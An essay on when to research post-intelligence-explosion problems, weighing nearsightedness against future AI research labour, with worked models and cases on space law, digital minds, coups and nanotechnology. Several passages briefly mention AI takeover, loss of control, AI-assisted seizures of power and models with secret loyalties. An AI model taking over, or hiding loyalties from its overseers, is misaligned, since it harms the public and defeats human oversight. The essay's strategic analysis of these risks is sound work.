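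For work on other problems, such as space governance, Forethought multiplies the improvement by the chance of avoiding takeover. If that chance were 50 per cent with an early arrival and 80 per cent with a late one, the relative value of early preparation would fall by three eighths, from the direct model's 15 at even odds to about 9. A tenfold difference in how many other people work on the problem matters much more, but Forethought does not estimate how many there would be by 2045 in its case for late scenarios.

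*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models timing over months instead of decades. An AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. A regulator limits the monthly risk of losing control of AI, but also limits how far development may fall behind schedule, because a rival could catch up. Safety knowledge lowers the danger of every later system, so early research protects for longer. Later research may be more productive, but it can't undo the risks the company has already taken.

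Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and he stresses that they are judgements, not measurements. Going from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. To stay under the risk limit, safety research must make the final system about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger nearly six times. Even with all the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research needs at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months in total, including development. If safety research is less than about 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

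A near-optimal schedule is to stop development at the start, put everything into safety for a year, and then develop at the original pace. The early pause adds little risk because three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. In this scenario, better AI makes capabilities research up to ten times as fast but doesn't make safety research more productive. Gan also considers that safety research may become more productive as AI improves, which would make later work more attractive.

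## When most of the later research is done by AI

If AI can make safety research more productive, it can probably do the same for research on space law or digital minds. This is the basis of the argument for deferral. If people succeed in aligning very capable AI, AI systems can study the remaining problems better and faster than people can today, and much closer to the time when somebody has to act. If people fail, the AI takes over and they can't carry out any plan for sharing asteroids. Either way, a researcher with a year to spend on space law would do more good by working on alignment.

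The argument holds if AI does far more work of similar quality before a decision is due, its advice is honest, and the people in charge listen to it. AI doesn't also need to be wiser than people in every respect.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the argument as an objection to their own case for early preparation, and they accept it for some kinds of work. If AI soon speeds up drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until that happens, because her results will then be a tiny part of what AI has found.

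The researcher in space law is in a worse position than the chemist, whose drug could treat patients in the years before AI catches up. Rules for dividing asteroid metals help nobody until mining is close, so if AI can write better ones by then, her draft may never be useful.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject deferring research as a general rule, mainly because some decisions will come before AI can help with them and some opportunities will close early. But they would largely defer work on nanotechnology and on technology that shapes people's preferences. They expect both to arrive late and see limited value in preparing now, beyond having a few people develop expertise.

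### Philosophy with a deadline

Bostrom made an earlier version of the argument in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He argued that a discovery gives the world information sooner than it would otherwise have had it. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, it hardly matters when the answer comes, and he quoted a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, proves that the winner could have done something important and didn't. Since a superintelligence would also be much better at finding the answers, he suggested leaving some of these questions to more competent successors and working to make sure that such successors will exist.

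Bostrom proposed postponing questions that could wait. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, he treated AI safety as a subject where early answers matter a lot. Supporters of the newer argument would also postpone questions that have a deadline, such as who may own an asteroid, because they expect AI to answer them in time. This is riskier, because if AI takes longer than expected to become good at space law, the first mining company may stake its claim before anyone has worked out the rules. A similar delay in philosophy would only leave an old puzzle about knowledge unsolved for longer.

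Some readers objected even to Bostrom's version. One complained that he treated researchers as interchangeable, although a gifted mathematician may have little to offer AI safety. Another argued that the hardest questions in the book concern what people mean by "value", so scientists should wait for philosophers to catch up. The second objection is a good one for questions that people must answer before deciding what to align AI with, but most old philosophical problems are not of this kind.

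The same chapter also recommended looking for ideas that could overturn existing plans and building a group of capable supporters and donors. In Ord's terms, these are course setting and growth, so Bostrom's case for postponing research did not apply to meta-level work.

### What an early year of research is still worth

Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra researcher-year falls in proportion to the total work that will be done before people need the solution. Suppose people will do 1,000 researcher-years of work on an asteroid treaty, and AI will either add 100,000 or add nothing. If AI helps, the total is 101,000 and an early year is worth about 1 per cent of what it would have been. If p is the probability that AI helps, then

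share of value left = (1 − p) + p × 1,000/101,000

| Chance that AI does the work | Value left in an early researcher-year |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 1 per cent |

Almost all of the remaining value comes from the possibility that AI won't do the work, and the amount of AI labour matters much less. If there is a 90 per cent chance that AI does the work, an early year keeps 11 per cent of its value when AI adds 100,000 researcher-years and 10 per cent when it adds a million. To decide whether to wait, the researcher mostly needs to know how likely it is that anyone will use AI on her question in time.

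This discount comes on top of the losses from nearsightedness. In the earlier example, the researcher had an 18 per cent chance of choosing the right problem, part and approach. Multiplying this by 11 per cent gives about 2 per cent. A year of drafting now would be worth roughly as much as one well-informed week later would be if AI did none of the work.

Early research would keep more of its value if AI helped less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI adds nothing, a 40 per cent chance that it adds 1,000 researcher-years, and a 50 per cent chance that it adds 100,000. AI still has a 90 per cent chance of helping, but an early researcher-year keeps about 30 per cent of its value.

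AI's help might not stay modest for long, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI does as much research as humans do, its research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continue, with efficiency rising tenfold and computing power 2.5-fold. At that rate, AI effort would grow a hundredfold in about 17 months. If the treaty has to be ready during those months, modest help is the most relevant case. If it is needed ten years later, AI will probably have been able to do an enormous amount of work on it.

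Such work could also be very cheap. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words a language model reads and writes) in late 2022, and that by early 2025 a better model cost about four cents for the same number. Someone would still have to decide to spend money on research into space law.

### Questions to put off

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose models compared early and late arrival, has since based a rule for choosing research topics on the prospect of AI labour. He wrote *Which questions can't we punt?* (to "punt" a question is to put it off) with Rose Hadshar and another co-author. It is about AI strategy, the study of how the transition to advanced AI may unfold and what people should do about it.

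"Nearsightedness and Course-Setting" argues that this field has more open questions than its researchers can study, and that AI will later provide far more research capacity, so people should concentrate on decisions that somebody has to make before then. The paper puts the end of this early period a month or two after capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level. Its rough guess for that date is five years from now, with a range of something like 1.5 to 15 years.

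For problems that arise later, they assume that a question can wait unless there is a specific reason to study it now. It is not enough that the subject is important and few people work on it. The table gives some of their examples.

| Subject | Put off | Study now |
|---|---|---|
| Space | How to divide galaxies and enforce the division | Useful concepts, coalitions and a rough picture of the next stage |
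| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems |
| Coups | Defences against plots that only much stronger AI makes possible | Defences against nearer-term coups |
| Digital minds | How exactly companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves | When such minds might appear, and which early decisions would be hard to reverse |
| Deals with AI | What goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal | Whether AI systems will be able to make deals before people want to make them |

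Asteroid mining falls between these columns. It will come long before anyone can settle another galaxy, but it may come after the early period. Under this rule, the researcher would first have to find out whether it is more likely to come during that period or after it, and a few weeks might be enough for that.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors make an exception for research on basic concepts, such as how beings with vastly different abilities could live together well. They think this may need so much serial work that people should begin now. They also suspect that AI will be able to do research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones, in which case better concepts would make a lot of later AI work more useful. One reader was sceptical, because this kind of research is among the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate.

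Waiting always brings more and better labour, even well into an intelligence explosion, so the rule alone would never give anyone a reason to start. "Nearsightedness and Course-Setting" recommends putting a little work into a first attempt at each of many questions anyway, partly in case the judgement that they can wait is wrong.

People who defer a question also need a way to tell when to stop waiting. *Superintelligence 29* includes an interview with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. A member of the reading group replied that overpopulation on Mars would have clear signs, while the point at which AI safety research becomes possible might not be obvious and might come too late. The member suggested choosing a signal in advance, such as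 a test result or a level of expert concern. The space law researcher could likewise decide to start work when a company orders its first mining craft, unless AI has by then produced a treaty analysis that specialists find useful.

### A factor or a filter

Ord replied to the piece in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreeing that the argument would work if people knew which topics would receive more than a hundred times as much research later. Since they don't, he argued, the prospect of AI labour should be one factor in choosing a topic rather than a filter that rules topics out.

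A 50 per cent chance that AI will do the work on a later topic only halves the value of doing it now. Topics differ so much in how well they suit a particular researcher that the best later topic is quite often more than twice as good as the best earlier one, and the researcher should then stay with it. If the chance is 90 per cent, the later topic would have to be about ten times as good, which is much rarer.

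Ord also calculated how a whole field should divide its work. If returns are logarithmic, each of several equally important topics should get work in proportion to the chance that AI won't do it. Suppose 100 researchers are divided among three such topics, and the chances that AI will do the work are zero, 50 per cent and 90 per cent. About 63 people should work on the first, 31 on the second and 6 on the third, which is still enough for more than a quick first attempt.

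In his reply, Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics but questioned whether a simple discount was the right approach. If early research matters mainly when AI help fails to arrive, he suggested, people should design it for that case. The researcher might write a short agreement that diplomats could use in a hurry, because a long study that assumes years of further analysis would be little help to them. He was unsure whether people can do more good in futures without AI help than in futures with plenty of it. The futures without it looked worse to him, but that doesn't show how much one person could improve them.

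Making AI help more likely may be more useful. The treaty in the earlier model could need anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. Its chance of success is 50 per cent with 1,000 researcher-years of human work alone, and 100 per cent if AI adds another 100,000. Raising the probability of AI help from 90 to 91 per cent thus raises the chance of a workable treaty by half a percentage point. Early research makes a difference only in the 10 per cent of cases without AI help, so to achieve the same gain it would have to raise the chance of success in those cases from 50 to 55 per cent. That would take about 585 extra researcher-years. Nobody knows how much work it would take to make AI help one percentage point more likely, but the researcher could work on this for a long time before drafting the treaty became the better choice.

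Another commenter drew a similar conclusion and asked whether Forethought should do strategy research itself or focus on handing that research over to AI successfully. Doing some of the research by hand can help with the handover because it can show what good work looks like, just as it's easier to hire for a job you know how to do.

Ord and Cotton-Barratt disagree mainly about how confident anyone can be that help from AI will come. Ord thinks it's hard to justify more than 90 per cent confidence for most questions. AI may become much better at engineering before it becomes better at philosophy. The intelligence explosion may happen inside a company that has no interest in the question, while outside researchers have no access to its tools. And people may need an answer well before the decision, so that they have time to get used to it.

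Cotton-Barratt thinks higher confidence is sometimes reasonable, because a technological singularity would bring enormous progress in many areas at once. He suggests that people living before the industrial revolution might have predicted that the world would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

They would have been right about the capacity. By 1967, two years before the first landing, governments had signed the Outer Space Treaty. But the treaty didn't clearly settle whether a company may own the metals it takes from an asteroid, one of the questions the researcher would now have to study. The analogy is good evidence that research capacity will grow, but weaker evidence that people will use it on a particular problem.

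### How much research AI does now

The strongest evidence that AI can do research comes from research on AI, including Anthropic's 26 per cent figure and METR's very rough estimate of a twofold speed-up at the company. A twofold speed-up is far from the hundredfold increase in capacity that would end the early period, although the two measures are not the same. Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to use AI for research on AI, but not for research on space law.

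Extra computing power can now produce more research on a single question, but probably not equally well in every subject. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026) discusses models that reason at length before they answer. The answers of early models of this type, such as OpenAI's o1, apparently stopped improving once the models had reasoned for about as long as they ever had in training. Tillman thinks companies have begun within the past year to build models whose answers keep improving far beyond that point. With such a model, a company could spend much more on one important problem than it had spent on any single training task.

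Tillman expects these gains to be largest in subjects where it's easy to recognise small steps forward, such as mathematics and hacking. A model can tell that it has proved part of a theorem much more easily than it can tell whether a new definition of a digital mind is an improvement. His evidence is mostly indirect, since outsiders don't know how much computing power companies use on each training task. But if he is right, AI may do huge amounts of research on some subjects for years before it can do the same for treaties or ethics.

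The Forecasting Research Institute's trial is independent evidence for this, because AI did worse in it on conditional questions than on ordinary forecasts. Much of the researcher's work is answering conditional questions, such as what would happen if governments adopted one rule instead of another. But the trial took place more than a year ago, and AI has become much better at ordinary forecasting since.

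This makes it reasonable to use different probabilities for different questions. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI will work out the costs of inspecting a mining robot in time, but only a 50 per cent chance that it will find a fair basis for dividing the proceeds. A year of early work on fairness then keeps about 50 per cent of its value, while a year of early work on inspection costs keeps 11 per cent. But she is also less likely to know whether she has made progress on fairness.

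Early researchers could help with that difficulty by collecting good and bad examples of treaty analysis and carefully explaining what makes each one good or bad. Developers could use the collection to train and test AI systems. It would keep some of its value even if every rule in the examples became outdated, because it would help AI recognise better work. Tillman expects extra computing power to become useful in more subjects as AI learns to notice small differences in quality.

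### Steering a field before AI joins it

The prospect of AI labour also changes the value of course setting. Suppose people do 1,000 researcher-years of work on space governance, and AI then does 100,000. A change of direction that makes all the work that follows 10 per cent more valuable gains the equivalent of 10,100 researcher-years if it comes at the start. It gains 10,000 if it comes just before the AI labour arrives, so waiting until then loses only about 1 per cent of the benefit.

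The early change still improves the human work by 100 researcher-years. But if AI later does 100,000 more, those 100 add very little to the chance of solving the problem. The main reason to hurry is the risk that the field can no longer change direction by the time the AI labour arrives. A 1 per cent risk of this adds another 100 researcher-years to the expected value of changing early, and a 10 per cent risk adds 1,000.

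However, an early change may be a mistake. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the chance of choosing the right direction is 60 per cent today and 90 per cent later (here, just before AI takes over the work), and that a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains. The table gives the expected gain in researcher-years.

| What happens to the field's direction | Choose now | Wait for AI |
|---|---|---|
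| People can still change it when AI arrives | 8,020 | 8,000 |
| An early choice is permanent, but waiting keeps the options open | 2,020 | 8,000 |
| It soon becomes fixed, even if nobody chooses | 2,020 | 0 |

Choosing a field's direction early is clearly better only if that direction is about to become fixed anyway. If people can always change it later, it hardly matters when they choose, and if only a deliberate early choice would make it permanent, they should wait.

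AI researchers are likely to be easier to redirect than people. They have no careers to protect and don't need years of retraining, so a new instruction may be enough. They could also look for mistakes in the plan. If they spent 1 per cent of their time asking whether they were working on the right questions, that would equal all the human research in the example. If they still went wrong, people could have them start again. A million AI workers could do 100,000 researcher-years of work in about five weeks, so a mistake in the research would be serious mainly if somebody had already acted on the results.

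That speed is also dangerous because governments might act on the results before human critics have read them. AI systems may also share mistakes. A million copies of one model could all overlook the same problem, without the disagreement usually found among a hundred human specialists. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors suspect that AI will learn to use existing concepts before it can invent better ones. If so, it may be slow to notice when researchers across a whole field are asking the wrong question.

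The people who instruct the AI may be the hardest to redirect. *Which questions can't we punt?* warns that coalitions and commitments to certain ideas could last well into the transition, and that people may not quickly defer to AI advice on strategy. One reader similarly argued that the best reason to work on AI welfare now may be to stop bad norms from becoming fixed. If space ministries are already committed to negotiating over ownership, they may ask AI for a better ownership treaty. The researcher might then do more good by persuading them to ask how to inspect a mining robot than by trying to answer it herself.

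## Which post-intelligence-explosion work cannot wait

Leaving a question to AI helps only if people can still act on the answer when it comes. If space ministries have already settled who may mine asteroids, a better rule from AI may come too late to replace theirs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several ways waiting can fail like this, as well as early work that would improve the help people eventually get from AI.

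### Problems that arrive before the help

Moderately capable AI can cause some problems that only far more capable AI could solve. For example, AI may become good enough to flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before anyone has AI that can help govern such systems.

An attempt to seize power is worse, because those who succeed can also stop others from using later AI to undo the harm. Suppose a small group uses AI to take over a government, and superintelligent AI arrives two years later. The group will control that AI too, so nobody else can use it to restore the old balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI alone, since AI systems could take over more easily with help from people who already hold some power.

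Problems that come this early are also easier to study in advance. For example, researchers can already test how persuasive today's models are, whereas no asteroid mine exists yet for them to study.

### Precedents and delays

The best chance to influence a problem may come well before it arises. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how large their drone armies become after an intelligence explosion. The internet still runs on protocols from its early years, partly because so many companies have built on them that changing them would be expensive. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has lasted almost sixty years practically unchanged.

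But old rules last only while powerful countries have little reason to break them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, and the United States withdrew thirty years later because it wanted to build them. The 1967 ban on claiming territory in space has constrained governments very little, since none could have used the territory, and nobody knows whether they would keep to it if space mining became profitable.

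Other opportunities close because they depend on slow human processes that AI can't speed up. Negotiations on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ran from 1973 to 1982, and the convention came into force only in 1994. AI could draft the clauses in minutes, but governments would still have to trust one another and parliaments would still have to vote. Officials also need time to learn. A minister who has never thought about digital minds may struggle to understand the subject in the few months she has to make decisions about them.

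MacAskill and Moorhouse particularly emphasize appointments. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for several years, and replacing one can take months or longer. If an intelligence explosion lasts two years, many of the people in charge at the start will still be in charge at the end, so anyone who wants more responsible leaders has to act beforehand. But this work soon becomes ordinary politics, where people disagree about which leaders would be responsible, and so many already spend time and money on elections that one more person may add little.

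### Agreements made before anyone has won

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whichever of them develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20 per cent chance of getting there first could then be guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources, instead of a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything.

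The expected amount is the same either way, so the deal is attractive only to a country that values its first resources more than later ones. Suppose each country values a share s of the total at √s. A sure fifth is then worth about 0.45 to the weaker country, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.2. The stronger country also gains, because a sure four fifths is worth 0.89 to it, compared with 0.8 for an 80 per cent chance of everything. Once the stronger country has won, it has no reason to sign, because keeping everything is worth 1.

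On these assumptions the opportunity shrinks gradually. If the stronger country's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent before anyone signs, it will demand at least 90 per cent of the total. The weaker country should still accept a deal, but the terms will be much worse. Overconfidence can prevent a deal altogether. If both countries believe they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 64 per cent, so their demands exceed the total.

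Keeping the promise is the harder problem, because the winner may be powerful enough to ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it would be very hard to make such a commitment credible, but suggest that AI could help. For example, two countries might each constrain their automated armies to obey the treaty, in a way the other can check. Nobody can do this yet, and by the time somebody can, it may be fairly clear who is winning.

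The same reasoning applies within a country. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no single person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could use AI to do so, those people will have more reason to oppose limits and more power to block them.

### Changing the help itself

Early work can also affect when AI help arrives, what it is like and who has it. Researchers can make it arrive sooner by collecting data, dividing a large question into well-defined parts, or building software that lets a model work on the question. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, applying it to a question three months sooner more than doubles the effort available for that question at any later date while the growth continues.

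Officials also have to be able and willing to use the help. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, civil servants in sensitive American and British posts could not easily use the best publicly available models. Governments can change their procurement and data privacy rules, but building trust may take longer. Politicians can already listen to impartial experts, yet they often choose advisers for loyalty or ideology.

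Whether an AI adviser flatters a politician or encourages her to question her views depends partly on the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask what a model should do if its instructions require it to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Someone needs to decide in advance how sure the model should be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

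Broad access to the best AI advice also matters. If only the leaders of one company or government have it, everyone else will find it hard to hold them to account.

### What Ord's list leaves out

Several of these conditions resemble considerations that Ord identified. Treaties and institutions that are slow to build are like work with serial depth, except that they need time for winning people's consent as well as for research. This can take much longer than the couple of years Ord had in mind. Getting AI help sooner is like self-improvement, because it raises the abilities of everyone who works on the problem later. Deciding how an AI adviser should behave is closer to course setting, because it changes the direction of a great deal of later work.

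Another reason to start early is that some opportunities to influence decisions will expire. In his Global Priorities Project essay, Ord justified early object-level research only by its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth. But if a researcher persuades delegates to add a good clause to a space agreement just before they sign it, the clause is valuable even if she recruits nobody, learns nothing and doesn't change any other researcher's plans. Ord acknowledged that he might have missed a major effect, and this seems to be one.

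Nearsightedness still makes her work less valuable if she does it now. In the earlier example, she had an 18 per cent chance of choosing the right problem, part and approach, so a year of work now was worth 0.18 of a well-informed year later. The later year would be worth nothing if the window closed first. Without AI labour, working now is better only if the chance of this is above 82 per cent.

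The prospect of AI labour greatly lowers that threshold. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI will do the work if the window stays open. If the window does stay open, her work keeps only about 11 per cent of its value whether she does it now or later, so she loses little by acting too soon. If the window closes first, her early work keeps its full value of 0.18. Acting now is better once the chance of closure is above about 33 per cent.

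A researcher may also target her work better as a deadline approaches. Once she can read a draft agreement, she can see which clauses are in dispute and which governments object to them. But she still won't know how a clause will work once robots build most of the mines.

### Space governance

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The main talks take place in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which decides by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. One of its working groups is drafting principles for the use of space resources. In April 2026 the group's chair announced up to six extra meetings to try to reach consensus by 2027, according to an automatic transcript of *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The group scheduled the first for 24 September. Ünüvar's *Space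 Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026) discusses the talks.

The group would produce "initial recommended principles", which are much weaker than a treaty. Even so, delegates had no common understanding on four proposed principles in October 2025, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). One proposal would establish for all countries that extracting resources does not inherently count as national appropriation, which the 1967 treaty forbids. This rule first appeared, in almost the same words, in the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020 and dozens more have joined since.

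Supporters of a wider agreement also hope to hold a summit, UNISPACE IV, in July 2027. The *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* from UNOOSA, the UN's space office, lists space resources as a possible topic for the summit. The Secure World Foundation, a space policy nonprofit, reported that by the summer of 2026 many governments supported the date but there was no consensus. Austria had offered to host and pay part of the cost, but other members would have to pay the rest. [Re]Group's *The Space Hotline and the SG Race* reports that members were still arguing over the agenda and who could take part.

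A binding treaty in 2027 therefore looks very unlikely, and the principles may be late too. This gives the researcher more time than MacAskill and Moorhouse expected, but she can't count on having much, because recommended principles can become law. Much of the UN General Assembly's 1963 declaration on space went into the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

Other bodies are setting precedents in the meantime. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, adopted its first top-level resolution on lunar exploration in November 2026. Ten countries have submitted frequency filings for projects on or around the Moon, according to IT-Online's *ITU sets sights on the Moon* (2026). Governments are due to consider rules for lunar communications at a conference in 2027, and decisions about who may transmit on the Moon could affect who can work there.

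The researcher should therefore set aside her formula for sharing out asteroid metals and work on the current draft. She could propose a date for reviewing the principles, or a clause requiring wide international approval for missions beyond the Solar System. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a clause might meet little resistance because space lawyers pay the subject little attention. She could also explain to delegates how quickly space industry might grow. Space governance has few specialists, so one person can reach many of them.

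### Digital minds

There is no comparable date for digital minds, but the chance to protect them may disappear as companies come to depend on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two commercial pressures. Customers will want companions and assistants that seem human, so companies will build AI systems that act as if they have feelings, whether or not they do. Owners will also have a reason to train their systems to enjoy serving people or to deny having experiences. They compare the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which farmers have bred to grow as fast as possible. An industry built on such systems would probably resist laws to protect them.

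These pressures also make it harder to leave the question to AI. A model may be able to improve theories of consciousness, but if training shapes what it reports about itself, as Suleyman argues of Claude, that training could also bias its research on consciousness.

Companies and US states have already set differing precedents for how to treat AI. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying AI legal personhood. In 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations and promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Suleyman's 2026 warning about model welfare shows that the heads of AI companies are far from agreement on the subject.

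Preserving model weights is a sensible early measure because it costs little and leaves later decisions open. If people conclude in 2040 that an old model had interests, they can still study it or run it again. Permanently granting AIs political rights or permanently denying them all rights would be much riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work now is research on which rights would be desirable for AI systems, and under what conditions. These might include rights to own property, make contracts and sue people who cause harm. Some rights could prevent serious injustice and give AI systems a peaceful way to pursue their goals, but others could help them take over. If AI systems had a right to leave bad conditions, the law might also have to forbid owners from reloading an earlier copy of a mind that had asked to leave.

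They also suggest minimum standards for the minds that companies may create, such as being able to express their interests accurately and to refuse a task for good reason. They argue that these standards should not depend on agreement about which systems are conscious, since people probably won't agree. This makes early work on standards more practical, though a company might then have to spend money protecting systems that feel nothing.

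### Concentration of power

The case for deferring work is weakest for AI-assisted coups, because whoever seizes power may also control the AI that was supposed to help with that work later. The risk is also easier to foresee than most, since governments have long experience of coups and researchers can already study models that might assist one.

Some remedies would take years to put in place. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the supply chain for advanced chips across several democracies, and making sure many parties keep access to the best AI. Other remedies depend on people who may soon lose their influence. AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines, but this threat would be empty once AI could do their jobs. The threat may have begun to weaken at Anthropic, where AI already does a good share of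 the research.

The right direction isn't always obvious, even for work that cannot wait. Wider access to powerful AI makes it harder for one group to dominate, but could also help more people design biological weapons. Putting all advanced AI development into a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would give the project's leaders enormous power. Researchers still need to study these choices. There is less reason to hesitate over testing models for secret loyalties or training them to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power.

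### Nanotechnology and other late arrivals

Atomically precise manufacturing, an ambitious form of nanotechnology, would build objects by guiding molecules into exact positions. In principle it could produce medicines and computer chips, but also new kinds of weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that living cells already build proteins from genetic instructions, so at least some forms of it are possible. They mention synthetic biology as one of many potential routes to it.

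Someone who drafts rules for it today can't know which route will succeed, what materials the machines will need or who will own them. AI should help a great deal with the technical questions, since researchers can study many of them by simulating molecules. No treaty or industry will lock in the rules in the near future either, so a large research programme now would be poor value.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would still train a few specialists, who could help with other problems that these technologies affect and might notice if a dangerous part of the technology arrives early. Mirror bacteria, which biologists would build from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life, are one candidate. Human immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create them unless strong new evidence showed they were safe.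 Little would be lost by stopping then, because nobody could yet make such bacteria and no industry depended on them.

The table compares the four questions. The entries are rough judgements, and the nearsightedness column refers to work on detailed rules.

| Question | Nearsightedness | Steering still possible | Window | What AI could do later | Work to do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space governance | Moderate for mining, severe for other stars | High, because the field is small | Principles due in 2027 but likely to slip | Most of the analysis, but little to speed up consensus | Review dates, thresholds, limits on missions beyond the Solar System |
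| Digital minds | Severe | High, because few people work on it | No fixed date; closes as industry grows | Much of the theory, though training may bias its advice | Research on rights, preserving models, reversible standards |
| Concentration of power | Low to moderate | Moderate, because powerful groups already compete | Closes as likely winners emerge | Little, if those who seize power control it | Tests for secret loyalties, legal limits, wider access with safeguards |
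| Nanotechnology | Severe | Low, because there is little work to steer | None in sight, except for parts such as mirror bacteria | Most of the technical work | A few specialists who watch for early dangers |

### Acting early in ignorance

Work can have a deadline even when no one knows what to do before it. The researcher may learn that delegates will adopt a mining rule next year but have no idea which rule would be best in 2045. If she persuades them to adopt a bad one, it could last as long as the Outer Space Treaty has.

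But doing nothing can also lock in a mistake, because without agreed rules, the first to act may in effect set them. Florian Rabitz of Vilnius University and Xiao-Shan Yap of Utrecht University warn that the first countries to build large bases on the Moon could control the land around them without formally claiming it. According to the Russian article *Учёные призвали ввести мораторий на промышленную добычу ресурсов на Луне* (2026), they want a moratorium on industrial use until governments agree on rules.

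Temporary rules make ignorance less dangerous. Suppose a mining rule has a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good a year for 50 years, and a 60 per cent chance of doing the same amount of harm. If the rule is permanent, the expected loss is 100 units. If governments review it after ten years and repeal it if it is harmful, the expected gain is 140 units, even though the rule is still more likely to do harm than good. If they have only a 50 per cent chance of repealing a harmful rule, the expected gain falls to 20 units.

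Repeal is especially difficult in a body that works by consensus, because one country that profits from a rule can block any change to it. The rule could instead expire unless every member agrees to renew it, but then any one country could end it by refusing. The researcher would have to decide which failure was worse. A rule that mainly prevents irreversible claims should probably continue by default.

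An agreement that takes effect only once the space economy reaches a set size, such as the 1 per cent of Earth's economy that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, spares today's small companies from rules designed for an enormous industry. But the details have to be ready in advance. If the space economy doubled every three months while Earth's economy stayed the same, it would grow from 1 to 50 per cent of its size in about 17 months, far less than the nine years negotiators took to write the law of the sea.

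Agreements that postpone a decision require even less foresight, but their record is mixed. In 1959 twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which is still in force and puts territorial claims on hold without accepting or rejecting them. The Moon Agreement of 1979 committed its members to setting up an international system for mining once mining was about to become feasible, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. This was partly because it also declared the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind", which many Americans took as a threat to private mining. Countries may find it easier to put off a decision if the agreement doesn't suggest the outcome.

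A pause on lunar mining would immediately disadvantage the countries and companies closest to starting, and it can't work without them. Postponing missions to other stars would sacrifice far less. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that even probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would need 30 billion years to get to most of the galaxies within reach, so a ten-year wait would make almost no difference. The effects of acting too soon could be permanent, because whoever settles a star system first may be able to defend it against everyone who comes later.

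Such a pause would still need enforcement. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to that speed takes at least as much energy as the world now uses in about eight hours. No company could do that secretly today, but it might be fairly easy after a period of explosive industrial growth. Governments would need a way to inspect distant machines before then, because a single undetected launch could be impossible to reverse.
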